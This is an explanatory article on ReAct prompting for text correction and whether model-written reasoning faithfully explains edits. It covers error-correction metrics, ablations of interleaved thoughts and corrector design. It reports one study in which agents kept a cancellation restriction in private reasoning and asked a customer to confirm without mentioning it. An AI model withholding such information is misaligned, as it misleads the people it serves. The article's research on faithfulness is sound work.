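# ReAct prompting for text correction, and whether its explanations are faithful

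## Text correction, written reasoning and the question of faithfulness

ReAct is a way of prompting a large language model to alternate written reasoning with actions, such as searching the web or editing a document, and to read the result of each action before continuing. Text correction means finding and fixing errors in a piece of writing. A corrector that uses ReAct produces a corrected text and, as it works, a written account of why it made each change.

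In an invented example, the model receives the sentence "She have lived in Leeds since 2019." It first writes a *thought*, which is text for its own use that changes nothing outside its context (the text it can read): "The subject is third person singular, so 'have' should be 'has'." It then issues an *action*, a command that a program carries out, which here is to replace "have" with "has". The program returns an *observation*, the new sentence "She has lived in Leeds since 2019.", and the model ends the task. The full record of these steps is the *trace*.

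The edit is correct, and so is the grammar in the thought. The thought may have caused the edit, but the model's training text also contained "she has" an enormous number of times, and learning that pattern could have been enough to produce "has", whether or not the thought mentioned subjects. Both accounts predict the same edit, so this trace can't show which is right. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually led the model to its output, which even a convincing explanation may not do.

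### Kinds of correction

Researchers mostly call the task grammatical error correction, which the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2022) calls "something of a misnomer". The standard benchmarks include misspellings, missing commas and odd word choices ("a big conversation" for "a long conversation") as well as strictly grammatical errors ("She likes him and kiss him"). Whether something is an error often depends on what the writer meant. For example, "I like the ice cream" is wrong if the writer means ice cream in general, but correct if they are comparing two desserts.

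Factual errors are harder, because the sentence may give no sign of them. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test set of Chinese professional writing by planting errors in clean text about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. One legal passage gives the upper limit of a fine as 300,000 yuan, but the amended law sets it at 500,000. The grammar is correct, so only someone who knows the law or looks it up can fix the figure. The language model GLM-4.7 fixed 38% of the errors in the purely factual part of the test set without outside help, and 78% with search results in its context. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, went from 31% to 68%.

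The two kinds of error also interfere with each other. Kai and colleagues describe a medical note with a misspelt diagnosis of urethritis. Models often fix the spelling and stop there, although the symptoms in the note point to a different illness. A reason such as "corrected a typo" would be true of that edit, but the worse error would remain.

### Edits, minimal and fluent

An *edit* is one change to a text, written as (start, end, old text, new text). The edit in the opening example is (4, 8, "have", "has"), where positions count characters from zero and the end position is excluded. The old text is empty in an insertion, so the start equals the end, and the new text is empty in a deletion.

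A change from "has eating" to "was eaten" can count as one edit or two, so a scorer that requires exact matches would mark a good correction wrong if the annotator had divided it differently. Bryant and colleagues describe the two usual remedies. A scorer called M² tries different groupings of the corrector's edits and keeps the one that best matches the reference. ERRANT, now the more common tool for English, extracts edits using a fixed set of alignment rules and sorts them into 25 main types, such as spelling or verb tense.

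Corrections differ in how much they change a sentence. The survey gives a learner's sentence, "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience." A *minimal* correction makes it grammatical: "I want to explain to you some interesting parts of my experience." A *fluency* correction makes it sound native: "I want to tell you about some interesting parts of my experience." *JFLEG* (2017), which introduced a benchmark of fluency corrections, treats a minimal edit as a small change to one or two words that fixes an immediate error, and a fluency edit as a broader rewriting or reordering.

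Bryant and colleagues concede that the line between them is blurry, but the distinction matters for explanations. A reader can look up the rule behind the inserted "to". The switch from "explain to you" to "tell you about" rests on idiom, so the reason given for it will be something like "more natural", which is much harder to check.

### Precision, recall and the F-scores

To score a corrector, researchers compare its edits with reference edits by human annotators. An edit that matches the reference is a true positive (TP), and one that matches nothing is a false positive (FP). A reference edit that the corrector failed to make is a false negative (FN). *Precision* is the share of the corrector's edits that were right, and *recall* is the share of the true errors that it fixed:

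P = TP / (TP + FP)

R = TP / (TP + FN)

An F-score combines them into one number, with a parameter β that sets the balance:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is *F1*, which weights precision and recall equally. With β = 0.5 it is *F0.5*, which is usually described as weighting precision twice as much as recall.

Take a text with 10 true errors. A corrector makes 8 edits, and 6 of them are right. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 comes to 0.67 and F0.5 to 0.71. Now swap the two figures, so that a bolder corrector has precision 0.60 and recall 0.75. Its F1 is still 0.67, but its F0.5 drops to 0.625. (Papers usually print these scores multiplied by 100.)

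In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) give the field's usual reason for favouring precision, which is that a wrong suggestion does more harm than a missed error. That judgement is about users, mostly language learners, and doesn't hold everywhere. Kai and colleagues chose F1 for professional proofreading because they considered both kinds of failure equally important. An F0.5 score from one paper therefore can't be compared with an F1 score from another, even on similar text.

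Another weakness of precision is that it depends on which correction the annotator happened to write. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 1,730 corrections re-evaluated in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o had differed from the reference. Of these, 36% were judged better than the reference and another 38% equally good. Two language models decided about two thirds of the cases and human raters decided the rest, and the models may favour the same wording as the corrector. Even allowing for that, many "false positives" are acceptable English.

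### Over-correction

*Over-correction* is changing text that contained no error. Language models are prone to it. Staruch and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches models to produce probable, fluent text, so they tend to make text more fluent even where the original was fine.

Over-correction is most visible on clean text. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested the small open model Gemma 2 9B on several English benchmarks. Its precision was 58.4 on learner essays but 29.4 on web text with few errors. Part of that drop occurs because the same rate of needless edits makes up a larger share of all edits when there is little to fix. Text with no errors gives a cleaner measure. On such text, Kai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 with an ordinary prompt made 0.46 edits per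 100 characters, or about two needless changes in a paragraph of average length.

The prompts told the models to change only clear errors and to give a reason for every edit. Because a reason was required, the models gave one even when there was no error to correct, often something vague such as "more formal" or "more standard".

One common remedy is *few-shot prompting*, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, without further training. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only instructions. In *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on Chinese text correction from 88.0% to 92.6%, as judged by humans. But they counted a rewording as correct if it kept the meaning, so their scoring was lenient towards over-correction.

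Goto and colleagues report that models still over-correct when given careful prompts and examples. To reduce this, they sample eight corrections of the same sentence and keep only the edits that recur often enough. On web text, this raised Gemma's precision from 29.4 to 40.8 but lowered its recall from 63.9 to 52.1.

Larger models respond better to instructions. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, gave Gemini 3.1-Pro a list of what to fix and what to leave alone, five examples, one of which needed no edit, and 15 sentences to correct at a time. Precision on a standard test of learner English rose to about 82, from about 53 with a plain request to fix the errors. The F0.5 of 78.32 was within 0.4 points of the best single model trained specially for the task. It seems developers can now largely control over-correction on learner essays, though the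 model then leaves more awkward phrasing unchanged.

### Reasoning before the edit

*Chain of thought* is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything already in the context. Reasoning written before an edit can therefore influence the edit, but it doesn't have to, because the original sentence is also in the context and may be enough to determine the edit by itself.

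An explanation written after an edit cannot have influenced that edit. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023) defines a task in which one system corrects a sentence and a second model, given both versions, writes a one-sentence explanation for each edit. These explanations may still be excellent for teaching.

*Reasoning models* are trained to write reasoning before they answer, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They do this without a special prompt, and users can often set how much reasoning they do. Karpo and Chernodub, for instance, ran Gemini at its low thinking level and GPT-5.4 at medium effort. Some researchers train models specifically for correction. *CSRP* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before correcting Chinese grammar, with a reward meant to discourage needless edits. The model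 had the highest precision of the systems compared.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, pointed out that a chain of thought draws only on what the model already contains, so an invented fact early on can spoil every later step. Their method lets the model stop to search, and the result enters the context before the next thought. A model correcting a text could then look up the size of a fine before changing it. Yao and colleagues also claimed that readers can inspect the reasoning "to understand the decision basis of model actions", which assumes that the model's actions are based on the reasoning it writes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this for planning tasks such as a text-based household game, and attributes ReAct's success there to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, rather than to the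 interleaved reasoning. Neither paper tested text correction.

### Who relies on the reasons

A learner treats the explanation for a correction as a rule, and that rule may be wrong. *RE$^2$* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's explanations of Chinese grammar errors were only 71% accurate when the prompt contained a single example. An explanation can also be unfaithful even when it states a correct rule, if that rule played no part in the edit. The learner then picks up good grammar but a false idea of how the corrector works, and will expect it to apply the same rule in the next sentence. If it leaves a similar error unchanged, the learner may conclude that the error was acceptable.

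An editor uses the reason to decide, often quickly, whether to accept a change. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students AI suggestions for revising a short proposal, half of them deliberately flawed. Students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, but 41% when they had to justify each decision in writing. The suggestions concerned content and structure rather than grammar. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), also outside text correction, found that the model's own explanations made people rely more on its answers, including the wrong ones. Reasons help an editor only if weak edits tend to come with visibly weak reasons, and a corrector that writes a plausible reason for any edit removes that signal.

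An auditor later reads the trace as a record, and some records are useful even if the model's reasoning was poor. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes an editing tool that logs which passages of a document came from the model. Auditors using that log caught up to 73% of the inaccurate edits. The log is reliable because ordinary software writes it. The actions and observations in a ReAct trace can be equally reliable, since a program executes the actions and returns the results, but the thoughts come from the model alone. Suppose a corrector changes a correct figure in a contract. If the thoughts don't reflect what led to the edit, an auditor may blame a misread search result when the search played no part.

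## How the loop of thought, action and observation works

Yao and colleagues built ReAct by making one change to the standard description of an agent, a program that acts in some environment and reads the results. At each step t the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t from a fixed set A. If it answers questions from Wikipedia, A might contain one command for searching and another for submitting the answer. Its context is everything that has happened so far:

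c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

A *policy*, written π(a_t | c_t), gives the probability of each possible next action a_t given the context c_t. In ReAct, the language model is the policy. It reads the context and writes the next action, both as text.

Choosing the right action can take more working-out than the model manages in one go, for instance when the answer depends on facts scattered over several earlier observations. Yao and colleagues therefore added L, the set of all possible pieces of language, to the set of actions:

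Â = A ∪ L

A thought is an action from L. It brings back no observation and only makes the context longer:

After a thought â_t: c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

After any other action a_t: c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Because the policy depends on the context, a thought can change the next action, though nothing in the formula guarantees that it will.

### From worked examples to a running loop

L is unlimited, so a model trained from scratch would struggle to learn which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues instead used Google's PaLM-540B, which was already trained on a large amount of text, and showed it the format through examples in the prompt. They wrote six complete traces by hand for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They wrote three for FEVER, where the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. Adding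 more examples didn't improve the results.

One of the six questions asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought in the trace is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The action search[Colorado orogeny] returns a passage that doesn't mention the eastern sector. The next thought records this, and lookup[eastern sector] returns a sentence that names the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" is ambiguous, so the next thought is to search for "High Plains (United States)" instead, and that page gives the elevation as 1,800 to 7,000 feet. After one more thought, finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] submits the answer.

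The model receives the finished traces followed by a new question, and continues in the same pattern. The examples show it the layout and how to use thoughts to split up a question, pull a fact out of a page, compare two dates or reword a failed search. The question-answering examples have a thought before every action. For tasks with dozens of actions, Yao and colleagues wrote examples with only occasional thoughts and let the model decide when to add one.

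The surrounding program sends the context to the model and cuts off the output at the end of the action. Without that cut, the model would invent an observation, since every example shows one coming next. The program then runs the command, appends the result and sends the longer context back. In this case, search returned the first five sentences of an article, or five similar titles if the article didn't exist. Lookup returned the next sentence containing a given string, much like Ctrl+F in a browser.

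The loop stops when the model issues the finish action or reaches a step limit, which was seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. Among runs with correct answers, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER took that many steps, so a higher limit would have gained very little.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues made their baselines by deleting parts of the same hand-written traces. One baseline kept only the actions and observations, and another kept only the thoughts, leaving a chain of thought. They also tried *self-consistency*, which samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer, and two combinations of self-consistency with ReAct. The scores below date from 2022 and come from a model no longer in service. HotpotQA scores count answers that match the reference exactly, and FEVER scores are plain accuracy.

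| Prompt | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if the samples disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if no answer in time | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on each task. On HotpotQA, ReAct still did worse than a prompt with no reasoning or search. It did better than that prompt on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail that the model has to look up. Correcting a wrong figure in a document is a similar problem. The best result on each task came from combining the model's internal knowledge with information it retrieved. Systems trained specially for the two tasks were far ahead at the time, scoring 67.5 on HotpotQA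 and 89.5 on FEVER.

Thoughts made a much bigger difference in long tasks. ALFWorld is a text-based household game in which the player might have to find a pencil and put it on a shelf, and some games take more than 50 steps. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the games, against 45% for actions only. On WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, against 30.1% for actions only. Yao and colleagues observed that without thoughts the model failed to break goals into parts or lost track of the state of the game. The kind of thought mattered as well. When they restricted thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, the best ALFWorld score was 53%.

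Small models couldn't learn the format from a prompt. The 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with any of the three simpler prompts. After they were trained on 3,000 traces that had ended in correct answers, ReAct became the best of the four methods.

### Reading the traces and editing the thoughts

To find out why runs failed, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA traces by hand, half from ReAct and half from chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct's most common problem was faulty reasoning, which accounted for 47% of its failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. This includes runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful. The rest of ReAct's failures were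 correct answers worded differently from the reference.

Yao and colleagues also checked the correct answers. With chain of thought, 14% of these relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct, so they call ReAct's traces more trustworthy. They measured how often the thoughts were true, but not whether the thoughts were faithful.

Changing a thought and watching what the model does next comes closer to a test. In one ALFWorld game, the model failed after writing a thought that contained an invented statement. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, the model completed the game. Yao and colleagues point out that editing two thoughts is much less work than typing dozens of actions. An editor might likewise delete a text corrector's wrong guess about what the writer meant and let the model continue from there, although this demonstration involved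 no text correction.

The edited game shows that thoughts can steer the model. But it is a single example, and the hints gave the model new information, which might have worked just as well in a message from the user. The example doesn't show whether the thoughts a model writes for itself have the same influence, a question researchers have since tested more systematically on chains of thought.

### The loop in current models

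The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) calls ReAct a "canonical control loop for prompting-based tool use". Developers now train language models to call tools, so most systems no longer need hand-written traces to teach the format. The programmer supplies a list of tools with descriptions, and the model replies with a structured request to use one. For Claude models, according to AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use*, the programmer's code then runs the tool and sends the output back in a message marked as a tool result, and the model continues from there. The final reply in the AWS example has the stop reason "end_turn", which marks the end of the loop as the old finish command did.

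According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), ReAct agents built on reasoning models read the accumulated context at every step, then write reasoning, a message and possibly several tool calls at once. A single stretch of reasoning may now come before several actions, so it is less clear which thought belongs to which action. The reasoning and the message are also separate texts, and either might explain an edit.

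Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) also made the thought a literal action by introducing a tool that takes a piece of text and adds it to the log. In a post of the same name, Willison remarks that the tool "does nothing at all", which is also true of a thought as Yao and colleagues define it. Anthropic recommended the tool for long chains of calls in which each step builds on the last and mistakes have serious consequences. The Decoder reported that it made Claude 54% better than the baseline at simulated airline customer service. Since December 2025, Anthropic has recommended Claude's built-in extended thinking over the separate tool in most cases.

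### Testing whether interleaving causes the gains

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompting that used actions only, but that comparison can't show why thoughts help. The gain might come from the thoughts' content, their position between the actions, or something else about the examples. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, varied these one at a time on ALFWorld and WebShop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* is an earlier version of the same study, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

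Bhambri and colleagues changed only the two worked examples in the prompt. To test position, they gathered the thoughts in each example into one long thought at the start. They had to change wording such as "Now I find a spraybottle" to "Once I find a spraybottle", because a player can't know in advance where an object will be. To test content, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. To test similarity, they took both examples from a different kind of household task, such as examining an object when the real task was to put one somewhere.

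The table gives the share of ALFWorld games that each model completed. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus played 60.

| Model | Actions only (%) | ReAct (%) | Thoughts moved to the start (%) | Placebo thoughts (%) | Examples from another task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
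| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not given | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped every GPT model, by 11 to 20 points. Claude Opus lost about 7 points, which could be due to chance with only 60 games. Interleaving therefore wasn't needed for success in this game. The models still had a plan to work from, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning was useless.

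The placebo result is less clear than Bhambri and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the content of the thoughts made little difference, and three of the four GPT models did at least as well with the placebo as with real thoughts. But two of those three did worse with ReAct than with actions only, so replacing their thoughts was unlikely to lower their scores, and the third has no actions-only score. Claude Opus did benefit from ReAct, by 13 points over actions only, and the placebo cut its success rate from 56.6% to 30%, a drop too large to put down to chance. GPT-3.5-Instruct shows a weaker version of the same pattern, but the earlier version of the paper gave its ReAct score as 44.7 instead of 50.7, which would remove nearly all of the benefit. On this evidence, the content of the thoughts mattered for the one model that clearly benefited from them.

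Bhambri and colleagues also reversed the order of the sentences within each thought, which changed every model's success rate by less than 9 points. When they added two invalid moves to each example, along with the game's reply "Nothing happens", all the GPT models except GPT-3.5-Instruct improved by at least 15 points. Seeing a mistake and its result seems to have helped these models more than being told what to do next.

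The similarity of the examples had the largest effect by far. When both examples came from another kind of task, no model completed more than 7% of the games, although the tasks share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the game required two. GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% with examples from another task when the thoughts were moved to the start. This dependence on similar examples was a general weakness of prompting these models, with or without interleaving.

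The WebShop results add little because the scores were so low that differences between them are mostly noise. No model completed more than 8% of the tasks under any prompt, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 40% for ReAct.

In *Visual Agent Bench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler comparison with somewhat newer models that could also read images. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write either a thought and an action at each step or just the action. In Minecraft, dropping the thoughts lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 55.2% to 48.3%, but Claude's only from 56.0% to 55.2%. On Android phone tasks, both models did slightly better without thoughts, by 1.5 and 2.1 points.

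The third task in that comparison is the closest to text correction. The agent is given a web page with a corrupted rule in its style sheet. It edits the style sheet, looks at the page and edits again to make the page match a target design. GPT-4o repaired 34.5% of the pages with thoughts and 38.2% without. Claude repaired 15.8% with thoughts and 17.6% without. On 165 pages, these gaps amount to six and three pages, too few to show that thoughts made a difference. Liu and colleagues say that the thought step "may not be essential".

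### What defenders of ReAct can reply

Some of the failures in ALFWorld may have more to do with format than with reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored zero under every prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the game's parser couldn't read. In another test they replaced 36 object and place names in the examples with synonyms, and GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 1.6%. The game still used the original words, so a model that copied "cupboard" from the examples may simply have issued commands that the game rejected. In the original paper, Yao and colleagues reported 78.4% on ALFWorld for a 2022 version of GPT-3, about three times what the newer GPT-4 scored with ReAct in Bhambri and colleagues' tests. GPT-4 may have done worse because it was trained for conversation and handled this style of prompt badly.

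A second reply is that the result may depend on the type of task. Putting the whole plan first works in ALFWorld because the room doesn't change while the player explores it, and Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on this. In the earlier version of their paper, they also limited their conclusions to sequential decision-making and left other uses of reasoning prompts for others to examine. They didn't rerun HotpotQA or FEVER, where the agent looks up facts and the best next search depends on what the last one returned.

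The models in the think-tags study are also old, dating from 2024 or earlier, and they learned to write thoughts by copying two examples. A reasoning model learns this in training, so the finding about similar examples may not apply to it. Studies from 2026 have tested newer models, with mixed results. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made five models, including GPT-5, use a think tool before every step in simulated customer service. Across three sets of tasks, success rates fell in 10 of the 15 comparisons. GPT-5's success rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6% on retail tasks and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline tasks, but rose from 24.9% to 28.7% on phone tasks.

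Li and colleagues trace part of the damage to agents keeping information in their thoughts instead of telling the user. In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop could only cancel the whole order. Without the think tool, the agent explained this and the customer decided to keep the order. With it, the agent made notes in its private thought and asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction. Reminding agents in the prompt to pass on such information reduced the harm. A corrector could likewise keep its doubts about an edit in its reasoning and show the user only the edit.

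Thoughts did help in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), which tested a system of several cooperating agents on abstract grid puzzles. Removing the think tool from one agent lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%, and cut the cost by 32%. A single chain of thought solved 30%, so most of the system's advantage came from other parts, such as dividing the work and running code to check solutions. It is unclear whether the tool helped because it gave thoughts a separate place or because the model wrote more before acting.

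None of these experiments involved correcting prose, and how well the results carry over probably depends on the kind of error. For most grammatical errors, everything the model needs is in the text from the start, so it could do all its reasoning before the first edit, as the GPT models did successfully in ALFWorld. But when the model checks a figure, it can't know what a search will return, so only a thought written after the result can deal with a source that is out of date or about a different law.

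## Building a corrector on the loop

Anyone building a ReAct corrector has to decide how much text the model reads at once, which actions it can take, how it specifies where each edit goes, what evidence it can fetch, how the program checks edits, and when the loop stops. Kai and colleagues made all six decisions when they built a proofreading agent for their Chinese professional texts, and they published its full prompt.

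Their agent has three tools. One keeps a to-do list, one searches the web, and one checks and stores edits. The prompt tells the model to read the whole text first and add a separate task for every fact that an outside source could settle, such as a date, a name or a statistic. The model scans everything else for spelling, grammar and punctuation errors. It then works through the list in order. It never writes out the corrected text, because a program builds that from the stored edits. The model's last message only has to say that the work is finished.

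### How much text to give the model

Correcting one sentence at a time is simple, but the model can't detect a contradiction between two paragraphs or use the rest of the text to work out how the writer uses a term. This approach also seems to encourage needless edits. Karpo and Chernodub found that models made fewer edits, and scored better, when they received several sentences at once. They suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly. Their tests used single prompts on learner English, with no agent.

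Errors in speech transcripts show more clearly what the extra context is for. In *Agentic-GER*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that corrects technical terms in transcripts of long recordings. In a talk about the history of medical devices, the speech recogniser had written that doctors won't be walking around with "death certificates". The agent flagged the phrase as odd and had a second recogniser transcribe that stretch of audio, which produced "deathscapes". The agent then chose "stethoscopes" because the speaker had mentioned a stethoscope earlier.

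Zhu and colleagues also tested a corrector that saw only one segment and its second transcription. On Chinese speech, it raised the overall character error rate from 3.12% to 3.37%, while the agent left it almost unchanged at 3.11% and corrected more of the terms. The agent also chose which segments to check and worked in several rounds, so context may not explain the whole difference.

The paragraphs in Kai and colleagues' test set average 466 characters, so the model can read each one whole, then use the to-do list to work on one small place at a time. Kai and colleagues also advise against correcting language first and facts second. In their two-pass system, the first pass changed the wording, and the second often couldn't fit its factual corrections into the changed text. It is therefore sensible to let the model read the whole paragraph, make small edits, and correct both kinds of error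 in the same pass.

### Which actions to allow

The simplest action would be to rewrite the whole text, but this leaves the model free to change anything, and it is slow. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) calculated that, for 31 edits to prose documents, writing out the whole corrected document takes 695 tokens on average, against 45 for a command that quotes a passage and gives its replacement. A replacement command also records each edit separately in the trace, next to the thought that came before it. The proofreading agent's storage tool accepts several edits in one call, which saves time, but one edit per call makes it clearer which thought belongs to which edit.

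*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models cope with a small set of editing actions. A ReAct agent receives a headline, a release date and first-hand material such as quotations, and has to find the background for the story. It can search an archive, insert a passage that a search returned, remove a passage from the draft, or terminate. The task is drafting rather than correction, but the insert action has a similar exact-match rule, which requires the text to be identical to a search result apart from punctuation.

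Chien and colleagues ran the agent in two modes. In one-step mode, the model writes the action and its content together, while in two-step mode it first names the action and then supplies the content. Two of the five models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout, couldn't work in one-step mode. For the other three, two-step mode reduced failed insertions, and GPT-4o's fell from 1.46 to 0.25 per article. But GPT-4o also searched more than twice as often, and an automatic judge didn't consistently prefer the resulting articles. Splitting the action is worth trying if a model keeps getting the format wrong, though models trained to call tools probably need it less.

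None of the five models used the remove action. Chien and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal that a draft is wrong. A corrector has the same problem, since a plausible but mistaken edit produces no error message. An undo action is easy to add, but the model may not use it.

The to-do list is an action too, and Kai and colleagues set strict rules for it. Each task must be specific, such as checking the claim that GDP grew by 5.5% in the first half of 2023. They forbid vague tasks like "Check the data" and tasks that combine two facts. They think that listing the tasks first filters out changes that are only matters of taste, though they didn't test the agent without the list. The drawback is that a paragraph with ten figures produces ten tasks and possibly ten searches.

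### How an edit names its place

The form (start, end, old text, new text) is good for storing edits, but a model must count characters to write it and can easily miscount. Line numbers are not much safer. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a study of code editing, found that models struggle to give exact line numbers even when the input shows them.

The greater danger is that a program can't tell a wrong line number from a right one. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) took 640 edits to Python files and shifted the code slightly before applying them, as happens when a file changes after the model has read it. After a shift of one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without any error message. Althoubi calls this a *silent failure*, as opposed to a *clean failure*, in which the tool refuses the edit and the agent can try again.

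The alternative is to quote the text to be replaced, called an *anchor*. With Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, for example, the model supplies the new text and the old text, which must match the file exactly, including spaces. In Althoubi's tests, exact quotation never failed silently as long as the tool rejected any anchor that matched more than one place. When the tool took the first match instead, about 2% of the edits went to the wrong place.

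Repeated wording may be a bigger problem in prose. Liu found that 6 of the 31 prose edits went wrong because the quoted text occurred more than once and the tool changed the first occurrence. A program had derived these edits from the correct versions of the documents, so the errors came entirely from locating the edits by quoted text, not from a model.

The storage tool in Kai and colleagues' agent therefore accepts an edit only if its anchor occurs exactly once in the source. When it rejects an edit, it returns a message stating the problem, such as a missing anchor, a repeated anchor, or an edit that changes nothing. The model can respond to a repeated anchor by quoting a few more words.

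Some coding tools also accept approximate matches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries an exact match first and then eight looser ones. The loosest ignore differences in spacing or accept a passage whose beginning and end match while the middle is only similar. In Althoubi's tests, approximate matching misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits that changed two or more passages at once. He proposes accepting an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the second-best match. That rule, together with a minimum anchor length, left one silent failure in 8,320 trials. However, the tool then applied only about half of the single edits to shifted files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

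A text corrector has an extra reason to require exact matches, because the errors it looks for are often one letter or comma long. A tool that ignores small differences may match a correct phrase elsewhere instead of the faulty one. Ignoring extra spaces and line breaks should be safe, unless the corrector also fixes spacing.

### What evidence to fetch

The builder has to decide whether the model may rely on memory for facts. Kai and colleagues forbid this for anything that isn't obvious, and they instruct the model to leave the text alone if the evidence is insufficient. Each search returns three snippets with a title, a link and a date, and a program cuts each snippet to its first 512 characters. This keeps the context small but may remove a figure the model needs.

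The loop matters most when sources disagree. In one reported case, a text gave government statistics of 18 at the national level, 136 for the autonomous region and 275 for the city. Two search results agreed with the text, but another gave 123 for the region. The model wrote a thought noting the inconsistency and the need to find out which figure was more accurate. It searched again, identified the source with 123 as out of date, and kept the original text.

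Kai and colleagues' simpler system chooses up to three queries before it sees any results, so it couldn't have followed up the disagreement. It might still have kept the right figure, since most of the results supported it. Kai and colleagues describe the ability to resolve such conflicts as the agent's main advantage, but they give only one case and don't report how often a second search led to the right decision.

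The agent's prompt includes the current date, which helps with a new document but could mislead the model about an old one. For example, a figure in a 2019 report may have been right when the author wrote it. The newswriting benchmark deals with this by hiding everything published on or after the article's release date, and a corrector of older documents could limit its searches in the same way.

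Evidence can also come from whatever the text was based on. Zhu and colleagues go back to the audio because a term can fit the topic and still not be what the speaker said. For a written document, the equivalent might be the contract that a summary describes or the publisher's style guide.

### How to check an edit

A tool that tests the anchor can show that an edit is possible and unambiguous but, as Althoubi points out, not that the edit is right. For example, a change from a correct date to a wrong one passes every such test.

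One way to judge the content is to keep only the edits that recur across several corrections, as Goto and colleagues do. With an agent, though, each correction would require another full run, including its searches.

Another way is to have a second model call, a *critic*, review the result. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue for this in *DocSync*, a paper on software documentation. They write that ReAct typically moves forward through its actions "without inherently proofreading its final output". Their system updates the description of a piece of code when the code changes. One model drafts the new description, and a critic compares it with the code. If the critic finds a fault, the program adds the critic's reason to the prompt and the model writes another draft, up to a fixed number of attempts.

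The argument is partly right, because a ReAct agent can check its work if the builder gives it a way to. The proofreading agent's storage tool, for example, returns the corrected text so far after each call. But agents in the newswriting benchmark never used the remove action, which suggests that agents seldom go back over their work. Reviewing the finished text can also reveal clashes between edits that each looked right alone, such as a singular noun from one edit and a plural verb from another.

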